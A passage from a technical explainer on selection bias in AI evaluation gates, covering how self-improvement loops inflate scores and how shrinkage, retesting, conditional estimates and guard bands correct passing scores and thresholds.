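| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's real gains were about the same with either test set, because a small set leaves more of the budget for trying new candidates. Each GEPA run in the table could score 1,000 answers, enough for only about three candidates with 256 questions. When the researchers raised the limit to 2,250, the runs could try 91 candidates with 16 questions and 9 with 256. The real gains on TREC were still nearly equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points, but the reported gain with 16 questions was 45.0 points.

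MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions in both cases. On TREC, the larger set doubled MIPROv2's real gain but required sixteen times as much scoring. This does not cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, because its developers measured them on separate test sets.

### Lock-in

When the current version scores above its true accuracy by luck, the gate becomes stricter for the next rewrite. Suppose the current version's true accuracy is 62.5 percent, or 10 out of 16, but it got 12 right. A rewrite now needs 13 to replace it. If the rewrite's luck is independent of the current version's, a rewrite with a true accuracy of 70 percent has a 25 percent chance of doing so, compared with 66 percent if the current version had scored 10 and the rewrite had needed only 11.

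This effect, which Hu and Tang call lock-in, also keeps out bad changes. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 55 percent would pass 20 percent of the time against a score of 10, but only 3 percent against a score of 12. An accidentally high threshold may therefore be beneficial on balance when most rewrites are harmful.

Some of the results fit this explanation. With 16 questions, when a change was accepted over a version already selected on the same questions, its measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, whereas the model predicts 9.7 for fresh questions. The errors still accumulate, because each accepted change adds its own error to the one already in the current score. The total rose from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten.

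In one small experiment, the researchers drew new questions for every round, which should prevent lock-in. Over three runs on TREC with 64 questions, the loop accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when it reused its questions, and the harmful share rose from 25 to 39 percent. The final real gain was 14.4 points, down from 21.3. Fresh questions make each comparison fair, but they also give each new batch of mostly bad rewrites another chance to score well by luck.

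The study did not isolate lock-in as the cause of these results. The runs with fresh questions also had fewer usable rewrites per round, and three runs are too few to be conclusive. Rewrites often resemble the current version and may share some of its luck, which would weaken the effect. It is also unclear how many good changes lock-in blocks. Late in the runs, 14 percent of rewrites beat the current version by less than 1.8 points on the held-out items, but differences that small could be noise.

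### Tests that allow repeated looks

A stricter gate could require statistical evidence before accepting a change. One option is an anytime-valid test, like the sequential capability test described earlier, which keeps its error rate no matter how often someone checks the results.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies such a test to self-improvement as a bet. The system runs the current version and the rewrite on the same questions and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its wealth on the rewrite at each remaining question. Its wealth is multiplied by 1.5 when the rewrite is right and by 0.5 when the current version is right. The system accepts the rewrite as soon as its wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first.

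Eight wins in a row raise wealth to 25.6, above the 20 needed to accept the rewrite. With one loss along the way, it takes ten wins. If the rewrite is no better than the current version, each bet is fair at best, so average wealth can't rise above 1. But if wealth reached 20 more than 5 percent of the time, a system that stopped there would have average wealth above 1. The chance of ever accepting such a rewrite is therefore at most 5 percent. This test needs more evidence than a conventional paired test at the 5 percent level, which needs only five wins and no losses, provided the system looks at the result once.

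ZayxShawn tried the betting test on small Qwen2.5 models, reusing 40 questions to make decisions and checking those decisions on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful line, and removing it was a large improvement. The keep-if-better rule accepted three or more changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of them brought no real gain. The betting test accepted only the one real improvement and used about 18 percent fewer evaluations. A conventional paired test was just as accurate here. When the harmful line was milder and removing it added about 18 points, the betting test gained 14 points on average and the keep-if-better rule gained all 18.

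In a second experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run. The keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100 percent of them useless or harmful, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The betting test accepted less than one change per run, and accuracy barely changed. The loss of accuracy may not be typical, because Hu and Tang saw a similar decline on Banking77 in their exploratory runs that did not recur in the pre-registered ones.

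The 5 percent limit holds for a single rewrite that the system chose before seeing the test questions. If the system picks the best of four rewrites on those same questions, the chance of accepting a useless one can be as high as 19 percent, even if the four results are independent. Reusing questions across rounds also voids the limit, because earlier results on them have influenced which version is current and what the model proposes next. ZayxShawn tests only one rewrite per round but reuses the questions, and acknowledges that the proof doesn't cover the whole loop. Even with fresh questions every time, a loop that tried 100 useless rewrites could accept five of them on average.

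### An error budget for the whole run

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite improved it. Such proofs are unavailable for systems whose performance is noisy. In *SGM* (Statistical Gödel Machine), Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of accepting any bad change during the whole run. Changes first go through a quick screening test, and those that look promising go to a confirmation test on new data.

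In simulations for a revised version of the paper, the whole run had an error budget of 5 percent, and the kth confirmation test could use 5/(k(k + 1)) percentage points of it. That is 2.5 points for the first test, 0.83 for the second and 0.045 for the tenth, and the total never exceeds 5 percent however long the run lasts. In a betting test, the wealth required rises from 40 for the first test to 120 for the second and 2,200 for the tenth. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides its budget similarly, giving the tenth candidate a hundredth of the first one's share, and reserves half of the total for errors in calibrating the evaluator.

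In one of the simulations by Wu and colleagues, a program adjusted its own method for calculating integrals. When the program relied on screening alone, 76.5 percent of runs accepted at least one harmful change, but none did when confirmation was added. In an image-recognition experiment from 2025, a change gained 2.9 points in screening but lost 4.0 points in confirmation, so the gate rejected it. Luck may not explain the whole reversal, because the models also trained for longer in the confirmation stage.

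Adding a budget for the whole run to an ordinary 5 percent confirmation test had a smaller benefit, and it made the loop accept fewer real improvements. In simulations of 40 rounds, the share of runs with any false acceptance fell from about 4 percent to 0.15 percent. The loop accepted 5.0 real improvements per run instead of 5.4 when the best available improvements were large, and 0.3 instead of 1.3 when they were small. Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a loop with a limited budget and a cap on the evidence per test will eventually stop accepting changes.

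The 2025 version's betting test carried wealth over from one proposal to the next, so strong evidence for a good change could help a bad one pass afterwards. In the revised version's simulations, wealth resets to 1 for each test. The revision also no longer counts an earlier acceptance on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 as certified, because the statistical bounds don't support it.

The revision allows limited reuse of questions. If the system fixes the rewrite first and then draws questions at random from a fixed pool, the test is valid even when some questions come up again. But passing shows only that the rewrite is better on that pool. A loop that has gradually adapted to the pool can pass a valid test and still do no better on new questions.

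These tests can also be too slow in practice. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate but leaves that gate out of its live experiments on software tasks because it took too long to run.

### Why stricter rules didn't produce better systems

Hu and Tang compared the keep-if-better rule with three stricter ones over whole runs. The first was a conventional paired test at the 5 percent level. The second chose the best rewrite on half the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used a threshold based on how often rewrites had helped in earlier pilot runs. None reliably improved the final instructions. With 16 questions, the split-half rule ended 1.6 points behind keep-if-better on average and the pilot-based rule 2.1, though both differences could be due to chance. The paired test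 fell 7.4 points behind on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

The paired test did so badly because it missed the real improvements available early on. Over eight runs with the smaller model on TREC, it accepted 2 changes, while keep-if-better accepted 22. Its final score was only 5.9 points too high, compared with 17.3 for keep-if-better, but its final instruction was worse.

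Stricter rules helped when the researchers tested them on one decision at a time, with fresh questions for each. With 16 questions, the average keep-if-better decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while ZayxShawn's betting test raised it by 0.02 points and the pilot-based rule by 0.28. The stricter rules did better mainly by accepting fewer changes. Keep-if-better accepted a change in 44 percent of decisions and the pilot-based rule in only 8 percent, but 59 percent of the changes the pilot-based rule accepted were still harmful. In a whole run on reused questions, lock-in may already make keep-if-better accept fewer changes, which would leave stricter rules less room to improve results. Hu and Tang did not try this exact form of the betting test over whole runs.

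The improvements available in each experiment can explain why the results differ. In ZayxShawn's main experiments, there was either one very large improvement to find or none worth having, and a strict test loses little in either case. On TREC, a loop could make several moderate improvements in a row, and a strict test with few questions missed most of them. On Banking77, where few rewrites helped, the paired test with 16 questions accepted no rewrites, which was about as good as any other result.

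One study, *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), did find large gains over whole runs from a stricter gate on documents that tell AI agents how to carry out tasks. The gate compares the old and new versions of a document question by question, can penalise a newly wrong answer more than it rewards a newly correct one, and requires the difference to be statistically significant. It had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, on average 8.7 points above keep-if-better.

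The study reports one score per combination, with no margin of error. Its gate also reuses the same validation questions, so the stated error rate doesn't hold for the whole run. The question-by-question comparison produced about 6.2 of the 8.7 points before the researchers added the significance test. Most of the benefit may therefore come from rejecting changes that break what already works, which none of Hu and Tang's rules did.

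## Correcting the score of an item that has passed

A developer usually has to report how good an accepted model is, but its passing score is too high on average. There are several ways to correct that score, and they can give very different answers for the same model. The examples below compare them using the earlier pool of models, where true values have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 6, the noise has a standard deviation of 8, and the gate accepts scores above 80. The models that pass score 85.3 on average, but their true values average 75.5.

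### Measuring again

The simplest correction is to test the accepted model on new questions and report only the new score. The gate didn't use that score, so selection doesn't bias it upward. Across all the models that pass, the new scores average 75.5, the same as the true values. This works for any distribution of true values or noise, and the developer needs no information about the rejected models. Hu and Tang used their held-out items this way. Retesting doesn't remove systematic error, though.

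The new score stays unbiased only until someone selects on it. Suppose the developer also requires the second score to be above 80. Out of 1,000 models, about 159 pass the first test and 50 pass both. The second scores of those 50 average 86.1, but their true values average 78.5. The extra requirement selects better models, but it also makes their retest scores too high by an average of 7.6 points. Something similar happens if the developer publishes retests only when they look good, or adjusts the model after a bad one.

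A developer who can't get more questions can split the existing ones, using half to choose models and half to measure them. This removes the bias but leads to worse choices. If the gate accepts the same share of the pool using half the questions, the noise rises from 8 to 11.3, and the accepted models' average advantage over the pool falls from 5.5 points to 4.3. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, found a similar loss in simulations of a job-training experiment, where choosing a site using half the data reduced the average benefit at the chosen site by about a quarter.

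### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves a score toward the average of its pool. If the pool averages 70 and its scores have a reliability of 0.36, a model that scores 85 gets a corrected score of 70 + 0.36 × 15 = 75.4. If the developer has described the pool correctly, the corrected score is typically off by 4.8 points. A single retest is typically off by 8, so shrinking the old score can be more accurate than replacing it with a retest. Averaging the two scores and shrinking the average reduces the typical error to 4.1.

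The distribution of true values in the pool is the prior, meaning what the developer believes about a model before testing it. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the scores. Here the scores have a variance of 100. The developer can calculate from the number of questions that noise contributes 64, which leaves 36 for real differences between models. This calculation needs the scores of rejected models too, so a developer who keeps only the passing scores can't do it.

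The correction also needs a fairly large pool of models. With 20 models, the measured variance of the scores could easily be 68 or 132 instead of 100. The estimated reliability would then be 0.06 or 0.52, and a score of 85 would shrink to 71 or 78.

Tweedie's formula removes the assumption that true values follow a bell curve. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examines it as a remedy for selection bias and traces it to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins. For normal noise,

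corrected score = score + s² × (slope of the logarithm of the density of scores)

The density describes how common each score is in the whole pool. Where higher scores are rarer, the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. In the example, the slope at 85 is −15/100, so the correction is 64 × (−0.15) = −9.6, which again gives a corrected score of 75.4. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, a survey of methods in genetics, notes that the formula needs only the distribution of observed scores, not the unobservable distribution of true values.

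The choice of correction matters when the pool is a mixture. Suppose that a tenth of the models come from a better training method and have true values centred on 95 instead of 70, with the same spread. A model that scores 96 then has an expected true value of 91.6, which Tweedie's formula gives exactly. Shrinkage that treats the whole pool as one bell curve gives 86.4. But Tweedie's formula depends on the slope of the density at high scores, where there are few models to estimate it from. This is a bigger problem for a developer with 20 models than for geneticists, who have a great many variants to work with.

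### Whether a correct prior is enough

If the prior is right, the developer doesn't need a further correction for selection. When the threshold is 80, a score of 85 already implies that the model passed, so learning that it passed can't change the estimate. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon about testing product features online, proves that with normal priors the shrunk estimates are right on average even among features that all cleared their thresholds.

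The usual objection to a Bayesian correction is that nobody knows the prior. Andrews and colleagues note that a Bayesian estimate is right on average over the prior but can be biased in either direction for a particular true value. They tested normal empirical Bayes on a study that picked neighbourhoods where poor children go on to earn more. The method reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. In simulations of 50 metropolitan areas, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so between 1 percent and just over 80 percent of the time. Coverage was worse on average where the true values were further from a normal distribution.

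For a safety gate, the hardest choice is often which pool a model belongs to. A score of 85 should shrink to 78.6 if a new training method produces models with a mean score of 75, but to 69 if the mean is 60. A developer testing the first model from a new method has no earlier scores from which to estimate that mean.

### Conditioning on having passed

Another approach ignores the pool and asks which true value best explains a passing score, given that only passing scores count. For each possible true value, the developer works out the distribution of scores above 80 and sees how likely the observed score is. The value that makes it most likely is the conditional maximum-likelihood estimate. In the normal model, it is the true value whose average passing score equals the score the model got:

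score = v + s × h((c − v) / s)

where v is the estimate, c is the threshold and h is the normal hazard.

| Score | After shrinkage | Conditional estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 74.0 | 18 |
| 83 | 74.7 | 64 |
| 85 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| 90 | 77.2 | 87.5 |
| 96 | 79.4 | 95.5 |

The two methods happen to give the same estimate at a score of 85 but differ at nearly every other score. A model with a true value of 96 would almost always pass, so the conditional method barely corrects a score of 96. But fewer than 1 in 100,000 models in this pool are that good, and models that score 96 have an average true value of 79.4. The conditional method can't account for this because it uses no information about other models.

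The corrected estimate is very unstable near the threshold of 80. Even for a poor model with a true value of 64, passing scores average at least 83, so a score of 81 is lower than one would expect from almost any model that passes. Only an extremely bad model would have passing scores that average only 81, so the estimate falls to 18. At a score of 80.5, it is about −47. Lowering the score from 83 to 81 reduces the estimate by 46 points, although the model is probably much the same in both cases.

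Geneticists use conditional likelihood for variants that pass a strict threshold. *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* applies it because the bias is worst when a study has little statistical power and an extreme threshold. Larry Hedges derived a similar estimator for published studies that report only significant results, though *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* says that researchers don't currently use it.

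Conditioning can be necessary even with a correct prior if the developer tests the same model repeatedly until it passes and reports only the passing score. Every model passes eventually, so a pass is no longer evidence of quality. In the example pool, a reported score of 85 then implies an expected true value of 70.5, not 75.4. The argument that selection adds no information depends on the developer reporting the first test, whatever the result. Statisticians have long discussed when Bayesian estimates need adjusting for selection, and García Rasines's lecture notes, *Selective Inference*, list papers on the question from 1994 to 2022.

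### Intervals for the best of a group

Andrews and colleagues apply conditioning to the best of a group, with the runner-up's score as the threshold. They estimate the winner's true value from its score, given that it had to beat the runner-up. Their estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and their 95 percent interval contains the winner's true value 95 percent of the time, whichever candidate wins.

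The interval can be extremely wide when the competing scores are close. With the threshold of 80, the same calculation gives a score of 96 a 95 percent interval that starts at 77, while an ordinary interval starts at 80. For a score of 81, the interval runs from far below zero to 91, so it provides almost no information.

The researchers therefore recommend a hybrid as the default. They first compute a projection interval, which is wide enough to cover all the candidates' true values at once, and then do the conditional calculation assuming the winner's true value lies inside it. The hybrid interval can't be wider than the projection interval, but its guarantee holds only on average across the possible winners.

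That is a reasonable trade-off when there is always a winner. With a fixed threshold and a single model, the average also includes tests that the model fails, and nobody reports an interval for those. A model with a true value of 64 passes about 2 percent of the time. If a developer built a hybrid interval for it with the researchers' settings, the interval would miss the true value in at least 11 percent of those passes, instead of the intended 5 percent. The purely conditional interval keeps its guarantee here but may be too wide to use.

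The job-training example shows that a correction can also be tiny. In the 1980s, a programme called JOBSTART trained young school dropouts at 13 American sites. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, while the results elsewhere were small and statistically insignificant. The Department of Labor tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 other sites, where earnings fell by $1,135.

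Selection alone can't explain the failure, even though it looks like a textbook winner's curse. In simulations based on the 13 sites, Andrews and colleagues found that the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90 percent of the time, typically by almost $2,000. But San Jose was so far ahead of the runner-up that correcting its actual estimate moved it by at most $3, and the corrected forecasts for the new sites were all positive. The original study didn't publish standard errors for each site, so Andrews and colleagues reconstructed them. They calculated that the standard errors would have to be at least 1.72 times as large to change the conclusion.

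Conditioning could still have missed a lucky outlier, as it does for a score of 96 in the example pool. But the San Jose centre also did well in another randomised trial with different participants, which amounts to a fresh measurement. That makes it more likely that the centre had real advantages the other sites couldn't copy, such as its links with local employers.

In the neighbourhood study, the corrections were larger. The estimated gain in children's later income rank was 12.3 percentile points without a correction, 10.3 with the hybrid method and 8.2 with the conditional method. The intervals averaged 1.1, 3.6 and 21.5 points wide, in the same order.

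### Subtracting the expected bias from a total

Sometimes the developer needs only a total, such as the combined benefit of every change launched in a year. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) studies this problem for online experiments, in which a company shows a new feature to some users and launches it if the measured effect is statistically significant. According to *MUSE* (2025), the paper shows how adding up only the significant results inflates the total and proposes estimators that remove the excess.

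A model with true value v adds s × φ((c − v)/s) to the expected excess, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. This figure already includes the chance that the model fails and adds nothing. The total over 1,000 models from the example pool is 1,549 points, or 9.8 for each of the 159 that pass, which matches the overstatement calculated earlier.

Nobody knows the true values, so one shortcut is to use each model's measured score in place of v. In the example, this gives 1,470 points, about 95 percent of the real excess. The shortcut works less well when the threshold is far above the models' true values. If every model had a true value of 60, it would overestimate the excess more than threefold, because noise puts some of the measured scores close to the threshold.

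The correction applies to the total and can't show which accepted models are overrated. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that the summed gains of past winners stay biased even with an unlimited number of experiments, and that a rule that exploits chance patterns can therefore look good on past data. A developer has the same problem when comparing two safety gates by the total scores of the models each would have accepted.

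In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends a multilevel model instead of Airbnb's version of this correction. Such a model estimates the spread of true effects and the noise together, then uses both estimates to shrink each result. This seems the better choice when the experiments are similar enough to pool, since it corrects the individual results as well as the total.

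### Repeated splits and similar candidates

Language-model developers often search through many prompts, keep the best and report its score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure called SIREN for reporting the result. After the search, the developer freezes the shortlist of prompts and takes a new set of questions. SIREN randomly splits those questions in half, uses one half to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other half to score the prompts, then averages the results over ten such splits.

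SIREN gives higher-scoring prompts more weight without picking a single winner. This makes its confidence intervals more reliable when prompts are nearly tied. In one simulation, 95 percent confidence intervals covered the true value as little as 89.8 percent of the time with one winner per split, but at least 93.7 percent of the time with SIREN's weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on mathematics and law questions with two search methods. Reporting the best prompt's score overshot the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points. However, the reference value was the score that SIREN's own weighting would achieve, and that weighting favors better prompts only slightly. A prompt that gets 40 percent of questions right receives only about 10 percent more weight than one that gets 30 percent. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's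 average, and part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points may be the best prompt's real advantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons mix estimation error with a difference between reporting rules. A developer who intends to deploy one prompt should measure that prompt.

Other corrections depend on how many candidates the developer tried, and similar candidates count for less than independent ones, as with the leaderboard variants. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, an August 2026 preprint, examined pools of 105 to 111 prompts on three text-classification tasks. Two estimation methods both put each pool at the equivalent of about 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. Prompts written by a language model were the least varied. A hundred of them were equivalent to two to four independent candidates, compared with 14 to 24 for handwritten prompts or paraphrases.

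Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 100 equally good independent prompts would score about 10 points too high, but the best of three would score 3.4 points too high. If a developer's 100 prompts are so similar that they act like three independent ones, subtracting 10 points makes the reported score 6.6 points too low. In the preprint's tests, correcting for the full number of prompts subtracted so much that it was worse than no correction. Correcting for the effective number gave a mean squared error at least as low as that of every other method.

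The effective number is probably a rough guide at best. The preprint also reports a bias of 8.8 points for the best of 100 prompts on 100 questions. Noise on that many questions has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the best of three or four equally good independent prompts would score only about 5 points too high. A single effective number may not describe every part of a pool equally well.

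### What the correction is for

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, argue that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. Suppose a developer picks a model with a score of 85 and a true value of 76, when the best candidate has a true value of 79. The score is 9 points above the chosen model's true value and 6 points above the best candidate's. The 9-point error is the one that matters for predicting how the chosen model will perform. The 3-point difference between the two true values is the regret, which is how much the developer lost by picking the wrong model.

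Correcting the score after the choice does not reduce regret, and splitting the data increases it. If two models differ by 5 points and each score has a standard error of 8 points, the developer picks the worse model 33 percent of the time using all the questions and 38 percent of the time using half of them.

Berman and colleagues compared the methods in simulations and found that none was best for every purpose. One simulation was modelled on a commercial platform for online experiments, where many of the tested changes had no effect.

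| Aim on the simulated platform | Best method |
|---|---|
| An error that averages zero for the chosen option | Cross-fitting |
| A small typical error | Shrinkage |
| A reliable 95 percent interval | Empirical likelihood |
| Choosing the best option | Uncorrected scores from all the data |

Cross-fitting chooses a model on one half of the data and measures it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. If the halves choose different models, the average is not an estimate of either model's score. The researchers' own method, empirical likelihood, widens the interval when the leading options are too close to separate. When one option was clearly better, the uncorrected score was best for every purpose, because there was little bias to remove and every correction added noise. The bootstrap, which estimates the bias by redrawing the data at random and picking a winner each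 time, often did well when the options differed moderately. But some versions corrected too much or too little, depending on a setting that nobody has a reliable rule for choosing.

### When splitting the data fails

Splitting the data works when each half gives an unbiased estimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that splitting can fail when the estimate comes from a predictive model, even if the developer trains a separate model on each half.

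Suppose that a chatbot's answers improve by one point for every 10 words, up to 300 words, and that extra length makes no difference after that. Nearly all the training answers are shorter than 300 words. A developer trains a straight-line model on half of them and uses it to choose an answer, then trains another on the other half to check the choice. Both models predict that a 600-word answer is 30 points better than a 300-word one, so the check confirms a gain that doesn't exist. More data of the same kind would only make the models agree more closely. Both would also pass an ordinary accuracy test, because they are right about typical answers.

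A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve this. Such models use regularisation to avoid fitting noise, which pulls predictions toward zero or an average where there is little data. Models trained on different halves of the data are pulled the same way, so they can make the same error, and a search for the best-looking choice can select one that looks good because of it.

Bastani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation of refugee placement, in which an algorithm assigns people to cities where it predicts they will find work. They built the data so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard evaluation method still showed employment gains of about 60 percent. Published studies of real placements, which used similar methods, had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains were zero. After seeing the criticism, one of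 the original teams produced new estimates without a predictive model and still found a benefit.

The alternative is to measure real outcomes. If past decisions were random with known probabilities, the developer can use only the cases where the past decision matched the one the new rule would make, and give more weight to those that were less likely to match. This method, called inverse probability weighting, needs no predictions of what would have happened otherwise, but it is very noisy when there are many possible decisions. The researchers found that 53 of the 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* relied on predictive models instead.

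Their criticism applies directly to reward models and learned robot checkers, which predict quality for answers and actions unlike those in their training data. It doesn't apply to simple averages. If a developer gives each model the same kind of test and counts the correct answers, each half of the questions gives an unbiased estimate, so splitting works.

### Matching the method to the gate

| Gate | Suitable correction | Main risk |
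|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a reward model | Human ratings of a random sample of chosen answers | A second reward model may share the first one's errors |
| Robot action checker | Recorded outcomes of chosen actions | The same simulator repeats its own errors |
| Output monitor | Independent review of a random sample of released outputs | Harm may be too rare to appear in the sample |
| Capability evaluation | Retesting and pooling all results | Testers may fail to bring out the capability every time |
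| Many checkpoints or variants | Shrinkage, then a fresh test of the chosen one | The final test may become another gate |
| Self-improvement loop | A reserved test set, used once at the end | Using it to guide more changes spoils it |

For best-of-n, robot checkers and monitors, the developer makes far too many decisions to correct each score, and usually wants to know how good the accepted items are as a group. The developer can measure that directly by getting trustworthy ratings for a random sample of those items. Shrinkage is less useful for these gates because much of the error is systematic, so the spread of the scores doesn't show how large it is.

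A capability evaluation passes models that score low, so the correction has to raise the score. Suppose comparable models succeed at a dangerous task 5 percent of the time on average, and the developer gives that average the weight of 20 earlier attempts, or one success in 20. If a new model fails all 30 of its attempts, the correction raises its estimated success rate from zero to 1 in 50, or 2 percent. Even 2 percent may be too low if the new model comes from a more capable generation than the comparison group. Retesting is safer in that case, although it takes many attempts when successes are rare.

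Shrinkage works best for a large batch of checkpoints, because hundreds of scores are enough to estimate how scores are distributed across the pool. The developer can use all the existing questions to choose a checkpoint, shrink the winner's score for a first estimate, and save fresh questions for that one model. If only a few variants are available and the result needs an interval, the hybrid method is reasonable, since there is always a winner.

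A passing score is harder to correct by formula when the item came from a self-improvement loop. The loop's rewrites resemble each other, each one depends on earlier scores, and it is hard to determine how many independent opportunities there were to pass by chance. Scoring the item on a reserved test set avoids all three problems, provided the loop has stopped before anyone looks at the result.

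## Setting the threshold to allow for noise

Correcting a score doesn't change which models a gate accepts. A developer might shrink a passing score of 85 to 75.4 and report the lower figure, but if the gate still accepts any model whose original score is above 80, the model is released anyway. To change the decision, the developer also has to decide how much evidence is enough and work out which scores provide it.

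### The score at which a model probably meets the standard

In the example pool, where the mean, m, is 70 and the standard is 80, a model's expected true value is 70 + 0.36 × (score − 70). Setting this equal to the standard, c, and solving for the score gives the Bayes threshold, which takes account of the pool as well as the test:

required score = m + (c − m) / reliability = 70 + 10 / 0.36 = 97.8

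Only about 0.3 percent of models score that high, and one that scores exactly 97.8 is as likely to be below the standard as above it. A developer who wants to be 95 percent sure that a model meets the standard needs an even higher score. True values typically differ from the shrunk estimate by 4.8 points, so the estimate has to be 1.645 × 4.8 = 7.9 points above the standard. That would take a score of 119.7, which is impossible on a 100-point test, so the test is too noisy to give that much assurance about any model in this pool.

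The table shows what happens if the developer halves the noise. The last two columns are for a pool of 100,000 models, of which about 4,800 meet the standard.

| Rule | Noise | Required score | Models that pass | Of these, meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value of 80 | 8 | 97.8 | 270 | 160 |
| Expected true value of 80 | 4 | 84.4 | 2,260 | 1,550 |
| 95 percent sure of 80 | 8 | 119.7 | 0 | 0 |
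| 95 percent sure of 80 | 4 | 92.4 | 97 | 94 |

Here, reducing measurement noise lowers the share of accepted models with true scores below 80 more than raising the cutoff does. With half the noise, a cutoff of 84.4 accepts about the same share of the pool as a cutoff of 90 with the original noise, but 31 percent of the accepted models are below 80, compared with 62 percent.

The developer can compare either raw scores with 97.8 or shrunk scores with 80, and the results will be the same. Comparing shrunk scores with 97.8 would correct for the noise twice, and a model would need a raw score of 147 to pass.

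The required score also depends on the pool's average. If the models averaged 60 instead of 70, the required score would be 115.6. If they averaged 85, it would be 71.1, so a model could pass with a score well below the standard because similar models tend to be good. This gives developers a reason to choose a comparison group with a high average, so a regulator might reasonably insist that the cutoff never fall below the standard.

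### What the two mistakes cost

How sure a developer needs to be depends on how bad each mistake is. If a model has probability p of failing the standard, accepting it has an expected cost of p × (cost of a false acceptance), and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false rejection). Accepting is the better choice when

p ≤ cost of false rejection / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

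*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses this rule to interpret decisions about whether a factory process is good enough. If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, the developer should accept a model with up to a 50 percent chance of failing. Requiring 95 percent confidence makes sense if a false acceptance is 19 times as bad.

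The rule also shows what an existing cutoff implies. In the example pool, a model that scores exactly 80 has a 91 percent chance of being below the standard. Accepting it is right only if losing a good model is about ten times as bad as releasing a bad one. Few developers who set the cutoff equal to the standard would say they believe that.

### Guard bands

A guard band is a margin between the standard and the stricter score a gate requires for acceptance. OIML's guide to measurement contrasts this with simple acceptance, where the cutoff is the standard itself and the maker and the user share the risk of a mistake. A common guard band is twice the standard deviation of the noise. OIML calculates that an item measured exactly at the resulting cutoff has a 2.3 percent chance of failing the standard, and that items with better measurements have a smaller chance.

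For the safety test, this guard band would put the cutoff at 80 + 2 × 8 = 96. But a model from the example pool that scores 96 has a 55 percent chance of being below 80. The 2.3 percent figure is based on the assumption that little is known about the item beforehand, so nearly all the information comes from the measurement. That figure is a good approximation when the instrument is precise, as in one of the guide's examples, where a factory tests resistors with a meter whose noise is a third of the spread among the resistors. The reliability there is 0.9, compared with 0.36 for the safety test.

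Even in the noisier case, the guard band guarantees that a model whose true value is 80 or lower has at most a 2.3 percent chance of scoring 96 or higher. The share of passing models that are bad still depends on the base rate of bad models.

A guard band reduces the consumer's risk but increases the producer's. About 10 in every 100 of those resistors are out of tolerance. With a small guard band, the factory accepts 84, including one bad one, and rejects 16, including seven good ones. Similarly, 4.2 percent of a manufacturer's ball bearings wobble by more than the permitted 2 micrometres. The manufacturer wants bad bearings that pass inspection to make up no more than 0.1 percent of production, so it lowers the cutoff to about 1.7 micrometres. It then also rejects good bearings amounting to about 7.5 percent of production, which is nearly two-thirds of all the bearings it rejects.

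The bearing target is a share of everything the factory makes, which can be misleading for a gate that few items pass. In the example pool, a gate with a cutoff of 97.8 also falsely accepts only about 0.1 percent of all models tested, but about 41 percent of the models it accepts are bad.

Reducing the noise lowers both risks. In a third example from the guide, with no guard band, cutting the measurement uncertainty to a fifth of its original value reduces the consumer's risk from about 0.1 to 0.04 percent and the producer's risk from about 1.5 to 0.07 percent.

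A guard band can also be set in the other direction. If police want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver broke a speed limit of 100 km/h, and their radar has an uncertainty of 2 percent, they should issue a ticket only at a measured 107 km/h or more. This margin gives drivers the benefit of the doubt, and a safety gate that blocks a model only on clear evidence of danger does the same for the developer.

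### A risk score of 0.18 and a limit of 0.25

Developers sometimes leave out the margin altogether. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, where a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. To illustrate statistical reasoning, the paper describes a system with an estimated risk score of 0.18 and concludes that it is acceptable because the score is below the organisation's limit of 0.25. The example gives no uncertainty for the 0.18, although templates elsewhere in the paper call for confidence intervals.

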